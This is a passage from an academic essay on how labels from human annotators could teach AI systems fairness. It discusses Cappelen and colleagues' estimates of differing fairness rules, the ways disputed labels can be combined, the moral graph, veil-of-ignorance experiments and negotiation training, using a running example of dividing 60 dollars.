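Designers could instead have people label how a discussion proceeds. Annotators would read the official's conversation with the AI and judge whether the AI presented the best objections to Parfit's argument, admitted that philosophers disagree and gave her time to think. They would not judge whether she should want a larger population. This approach suits the labels better, since they mostly show how people want to be treated.

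Researchers could test such labels without knowing the right answer. They could write pairs of conversations that use the same methods, one arguing for a larger population and the other for a smaller one. If annotators or a detector flagged only one conversation in each pair, they would be reacting to the conclusion. Passing this test would not prove that the methods were fair, since a detector could label the same trick as fair on both sides.

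Annotators would still need standards for moral argument. A vivid description of one child's suffering may seem manipulative to one annotator and highly relevant to another. Del Pinal and colleagues' results also suggest that an AI could absorb an ethical outlook from the kind of reasoning annotators approve of. If they mostly approved of arguments that add up benefits, the AI might come to favour the conclusions those arguments support, even though nobody had labelled those conclusions.

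A conversation can also be fair to everyone in it but unfair to other people. Two builders may negotiate honestly over how to share the profit from overcharging a client. Future people take no part in the official's conversation, so a label based only on how the AI treats her leaves out whether her decision is fair to them. Annotators could require the AI to mention future people's interests, but part of the official's decision is how much weight those interests deserve.

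Fair discussions of the same question can also reach different conclusions. An official who first pictures a vast population with lives barely worth living may reject Parfit's argument, while one who first agrees to each step may accept it. If both conversations deserve a "fair" label, the labels give no reason to prefer either conclusion. The labels could help train an AI to support officials as they think through the question, but an AI that had to choose a population policy alone would need some other basis.

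## When people disagree about what is fair

Two people, A and B, earn 60 dollars together and have to divide it. A worked for 10 hours and produced 20 dollars of the total, while B worked for 5 hours and produced 40. Neither lied to the other or applied any pressure. Three familiar rules divide the money differently:

| Rule | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 |
| Shares by output | 20 | 40 |
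| Shares by hours | 40 | 20 |

If A and B had worked equally long and produced equally much, each would get 30 dollars under every rule. Annotators who held different rules would then give identical labels, and a learner could not tell which rule to apply when dividing the money by hours gives a different result from dividing it by output. Labels on scams and good advice similarly did not show which of two rules about manipulation to apply. With fairness, though, labelling harder cases may not solve the problem, because different annotators may follow different rules.

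### Evidence that people hold different rules

Many experiments on fairness can't reveal this disagreement because the players divide money that nobody earned, as in the ultimatum game that Treiman and colleagues used. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* that an equal split is relatively uncontroversial in that case, so they had participants produce the money first.

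Researchers gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about 50 dollars. Each student could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games. The amount invested was under the student's control, like hours of work, but chance determined whether it doubled or quadrupled in value. In each game, both players proposed how to divide what the pair had produced, and the researchers paid out one proposal, chosen at random. If one player invested 200 kroner at the low rate and the other 100 at the high rate, each produced 400. Dividing the total equally or by output would give each player 400 kroner, while dividing it by investment would give the first about 533 and the second about 267.

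A proposal does not directly show which rule someone holds, because people also want money. On average, the students offered their partners 27% of the total, and 31% of the offers were zero. Cappelen and colleagues therefore assumed that each student chose the amount to keep, *y*, that maximised

V(y) = γy − β(y − m)² / (2X).

Here *X* is the total, *m* is the amount the student's own rule says he should get, and γ and β are the weights on money and fairness. Unless the limits on *y* get in the way, the best choice is

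y = m + γX/β.

In the 60-dollar example, suppose B proposes to keep 40 dollars. He may believe that shares should match output and follow that rule exactly, or he may believe in equal shares and take 10 dollars more than he thinks is fair, which the formula predicts if γ/β is one-sixth. If A and B had each produced 30 dollars, B would keep 30 under the first explanation but still keep 40 under the second. Watching people divide money in several situations can therefore help to separate their principles from their self-interest, but only if the formula describes their behaviour well. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because the formula is an assumption about how people turn wants into actions.

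Cappelen and colleagues used this method to estimate that 43.5% of the students believed in equal shares, 38.1% in shares by investment and 18.4% in shares by output. The standard errors are between 7 and 9 percentage points, so the order of the two largest groups is uncertain. Leaving out any of the rules made the model fit much worse. The researchers did not try to classify individual students because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the rules recommended.

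The students' disagreement about fairness seems mostly real, rather than a result of each student picking whichever rule suited them at the time. Picking rules that way would have let them justify keeping 59% of the money on average when the players differed, compared with 50% when the players were identical. They actually asked for 73% and 71%, a difference that could be chance. The students were a fairly uniform group, so a wider population might disagree more and might hold other rules, such as giving more to whoever needs it more.

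Among students, the most common offer in the ultimatum game is almost always half, but behaviour in such games varies much more across cultures. For *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran bargaining and cooperation games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, nomadic herders and farmers. The differences between these societies were much larger than those earlier studies had found between groups, though people in every society behaved as if they cared about more than their own gains.

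People tended to be more generous and cooperative in the games if their society relied more on markets and they gained more from cooperating in everyday life. Their play often resembled how they dealt with each other outside the games. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain how people played. A designer who recruits annotators from one country and balances them by age and sex could therefore miss most of the variation. The games do not show which rule of fairness each society held, because an offer can also reflect worry that a lower one would be rejected.

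### Combining the labels

Suppose that of 100 annotators, 44 favour equal shares, 38 favour shares by hours and 18 favour shares by output. These are roughly the proportions that Cappelen and colleagues estimated, with hours in place of investment. If the annotators vote on whether each split of the 60 dollars is fair, most will call any given split unfair. If each names one fair split, equal shares win with 44 votes. If they choose only between equal shares and shares by hours, the 18 who favour output would probably choose equal shares, which give B more, and equal shares would win by 62 to 38.

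Majority labels can also teach a learner a rule that most annotators reject. The table adds two easier cases and gives A's share first.

| Case | Equal shares (44) | Shares by hours (38) | Shares by output (18) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worked twice as long as B and produced twice as much | 30–30 | 40–20 | 40–20 | 40–20, with 56 votes |
| Both worked equally long, but B produced twice as much | 30–30 | 30–30 | 20–40 | 30–30, with 82 votes |
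| A worked twice as long, but B produced twice as much | 30–30 | 40–20 | 20–40 | None |

Of the three rules, only shares by hours fits both majority labels, although different people made up each majority. A learner trained on the first two cases would therefore apply that rule to the third and give A 40 dollars, which 62 of the 100 annotators consider unfair.

A designer could instead keep the whole spread of judgements, and record that 44 annotators favoured one split, 38 another and 18 the third. A model trained on this record could learn that the case is disputed. If A and B asked an AI for advice, it could explain the three rules and say how many people hold each. But an AI that has to divide the money itself needs a single answer. Averaging the annotators' judgements would give A

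0.44 × 30 + 0.38 × 40 + 0.18 × 20 = 32 dollars,

a split that none of them considers fair. The AI could also pick a rule at random in these proportions. Some annotators would then agree with every decision, but two pairs of workers with identical records could receive different splits.

The spread of labels for a single case also doesn't show people's reasons. In the first row of the table, 56 annotators favour giving A 40 dollars, some because of her hours and others because of her output. To tell these two groups apart, a designer has to record which annotator gave which label.

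Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use such records to sort people into groups with similar priorities and learn a separate value system for each group. They judge the result by how well each group's value system predicts its members' preferences and by how much the most similar groups differ. These aims conflict, because adding groups improves the predictions but tends to make the groups more alike. In the three cases above, the best single rule, shares by hours, would match 59% of the annotators' judgements. Adding a group for equal shares would raise this to 88%, and a third group would raise it to 100%. Stopping at two groups would keep the description compact but leave out the 18 annotators who believe in shares by output.

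In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) present another version of the method, which learns a value system for each individual. They describe combining these into a consensus as a separate step, which lets a designer see whose values a compromise overrides. But the researchers tested both versions in simulations, so it is unclear how well either version would separate people's fairness rules using real labels.

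Separate value systems work well when each person can have their own AI, but they do not settle how to divide something between people who disagree about what is fair. Suppose A and B have 60 dollars to split. A believes in shares by hours and B in shares by output, and each standard gives the person who holds it 40 dollars. Both assistants would represent their users accurately by asking for 40 dollars, but together they would be asking for 20 dollars more than there is.

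### Seeking agreement on a procedure

Some researchers look for a procedure that people accept even when they disagree about the answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose the moral graph, a record of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. They object to voting on values or averaging them, arguing that different values suit different situations and that people's values improve as they learn what matters to them, which an average would ignore.

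They tried it with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one was about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The procedure then had three stages.

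1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the result on a "values card".
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser, and the researchers drew an arrow between the two values if a majority agreed.
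3. An algorithm called PageRank, originally designed for ranking web pages, ranked the values. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that themselves score well.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In the survey that followed, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of those asked, 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. The paper's abstract describes this as 89% thinking the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. The survey question was narrower, since it concerned only the position of the participant's own value among its neighbours.

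The ranking can also give weight to experience without anyone appointing experts. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one example, and relevant experience does not guarantee wiser values.

The stories GPT-4 wrote are a more serious weakness. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. An annotator looking for manipulation would have reason to examine these stories. The procedure also depends on majorities, although people vote on comparisons between values rather than on individual values. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants judged the graph without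 seeing how an AI would use it.

For the 60 dollars, the method might find a value that both sides consider wiser than their own, such as honouring what A and B expected when they started work. That could settle the matter if they had agreed on hourly pay, but if they had agreed on nothing, every extra dollar for A would still come from B. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts over power to have no balancing value. They think these would appear in the graph as cycles, in which people judge one value wiser than a second, the second wiser than a third, and the third wiser than the first. They found only one small cycle, but their method cannot resolve cycles, and they suggest using separate models or a vote.

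Another procedure hides from people how a decision will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their position in the group were more likely than those who did to want the AI to prioritise the worst-off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after they learned how it would affect them.

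A veil of ignorance can remove self-interest, but people may still disagree about principles. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B would expect 30 dollars on average under each of the three rules, so expected gain gives her no reason to prefer one. If she dislikes risk, she will lean towards equal shares, which guarantee her 30. But if she believes that people who work more hours deserve a larger share, hiding her identity does not change that belief. Cappelen and colleagues' estimates suggest that such differences are common, since they found three fairness rules after allowing for self-interest.

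Negotiation keeps the disagreement explicit. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model by having two copies of it negotiate. They used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed aims, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. The copies had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. Another AI, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without agreement scored zero.

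During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 compare models on 100 new conflicts. Excluding cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers, GPT-5.2 judged the trained model better at resolving the conflict than the original model 63% of the time, and better than a model trained for the same goal without negotiation 73% of the time. The model trained without negotiation did worse than the original, often because its proposals were impractical. Practice at negotiating may therefore help with conflict in a way that training on a shared goal alone does not, though the experiment did not separate the effect of negotiating from that of practising on dilemmas.

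In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommended guiding the client to tell the authorities voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure. The advice reconciles confidentiality with justice if the client cooperates, but if he refuses, the therapist still has to choose between them.

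No people judged these results, and each negotiation had only two parties. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also warn that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. Every failure scores zero, so the model has a reason to settle even on unfair terms. Suppose A and B each ask for 40 of the 60 dollars and split the difference, which gives them 30 each. If A had opened by asking for 50, splitting the difference would have given her 35. Both agreements would count as successes, but in the second A gains 5 dollars by demanding more than her own rule allows.

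### Whether people agree more about procedures

Anyone who rejects an outcome can also reject the procedure that led to it. In the 60-dollar example, having each annotator name one fair split gives A 30 dollars, averaging their judgements gives her 32, and learning a rule from majority labels gives her 40. If A knows this, she has a reason to argue for the last procedure, and B has a reason to argue against it. They could look for a fair way to choose between procedures, but they may disagree about that too, and about how to settle that disagreement, with no guaranteed end. Designers face this regress as soon as they decide how to combine labels, and they can't use labels to make that first decision.

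One reply is that people may agree more about procedures than about outcomes. Two people who would divide the money differently might both accept a coin toss or a decision by someone they both trust. The regress would then stop in practice at the first procedure that nearly everyone accepts, even if a critic could still ask why that procedure is fair.

The moral graph trial gives this reply some support, because most participants accepted the position of their own value in a graph of 85. But they accepted it after the fact, and none had chosen the procedure over a rival. For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues had similar groups of Americans submit statements and vote on them. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant survey question, which suggests that people distinguish between better and worse procedures but doesn't show how many would have agreed on one in advance. Participants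 also had little to lose, since the graph didn't determine any payments.

Weidinger and co-authors' experiments come closer to testing people who have something at stake, because some participants kept to a principle when they had a selfish reason to abandon it. However, the researchers imposed the veil, so the results do not show that people would choose it. The negotiation study involved no people. There is little reason to assume that Americans' approval would carry over to other countries, because the players in Henrich and colleagues' games closely followed the habits of their own societies.

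Researchers could test the reply more directly by recruiting people known to hold different rules of fairness, offering them several procedures for dividing real money, and asking them to choose one before they know what it will give them. If agreement on the procedure was much higher than on the split, and the losers still accepted the result, the reply would have good support. The evidence so far shows that people can accept a procedure whose result they would not have chosen, but not that they generally agree more about procedures than about results.

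People may agree more easily on narrower points, such as whether each party was honest. Suppose B hides 12 of the 40 dollars he produced, so that A thinks there are only 48 to share. This costs A 6 dollars under equal shares and 8 under shares by hours, but nothing under shares by output, because she still receives the 20 she produced. People who favour any of the three rules could still agree that B deceived her. This is plausible because annotators have sometimes agreed more closely about deception than about manipulation in general. An AI could learn from such labels that both parties should know there are 60 dollars to divide, though A and B would still have to settle on a rule for dividing them.
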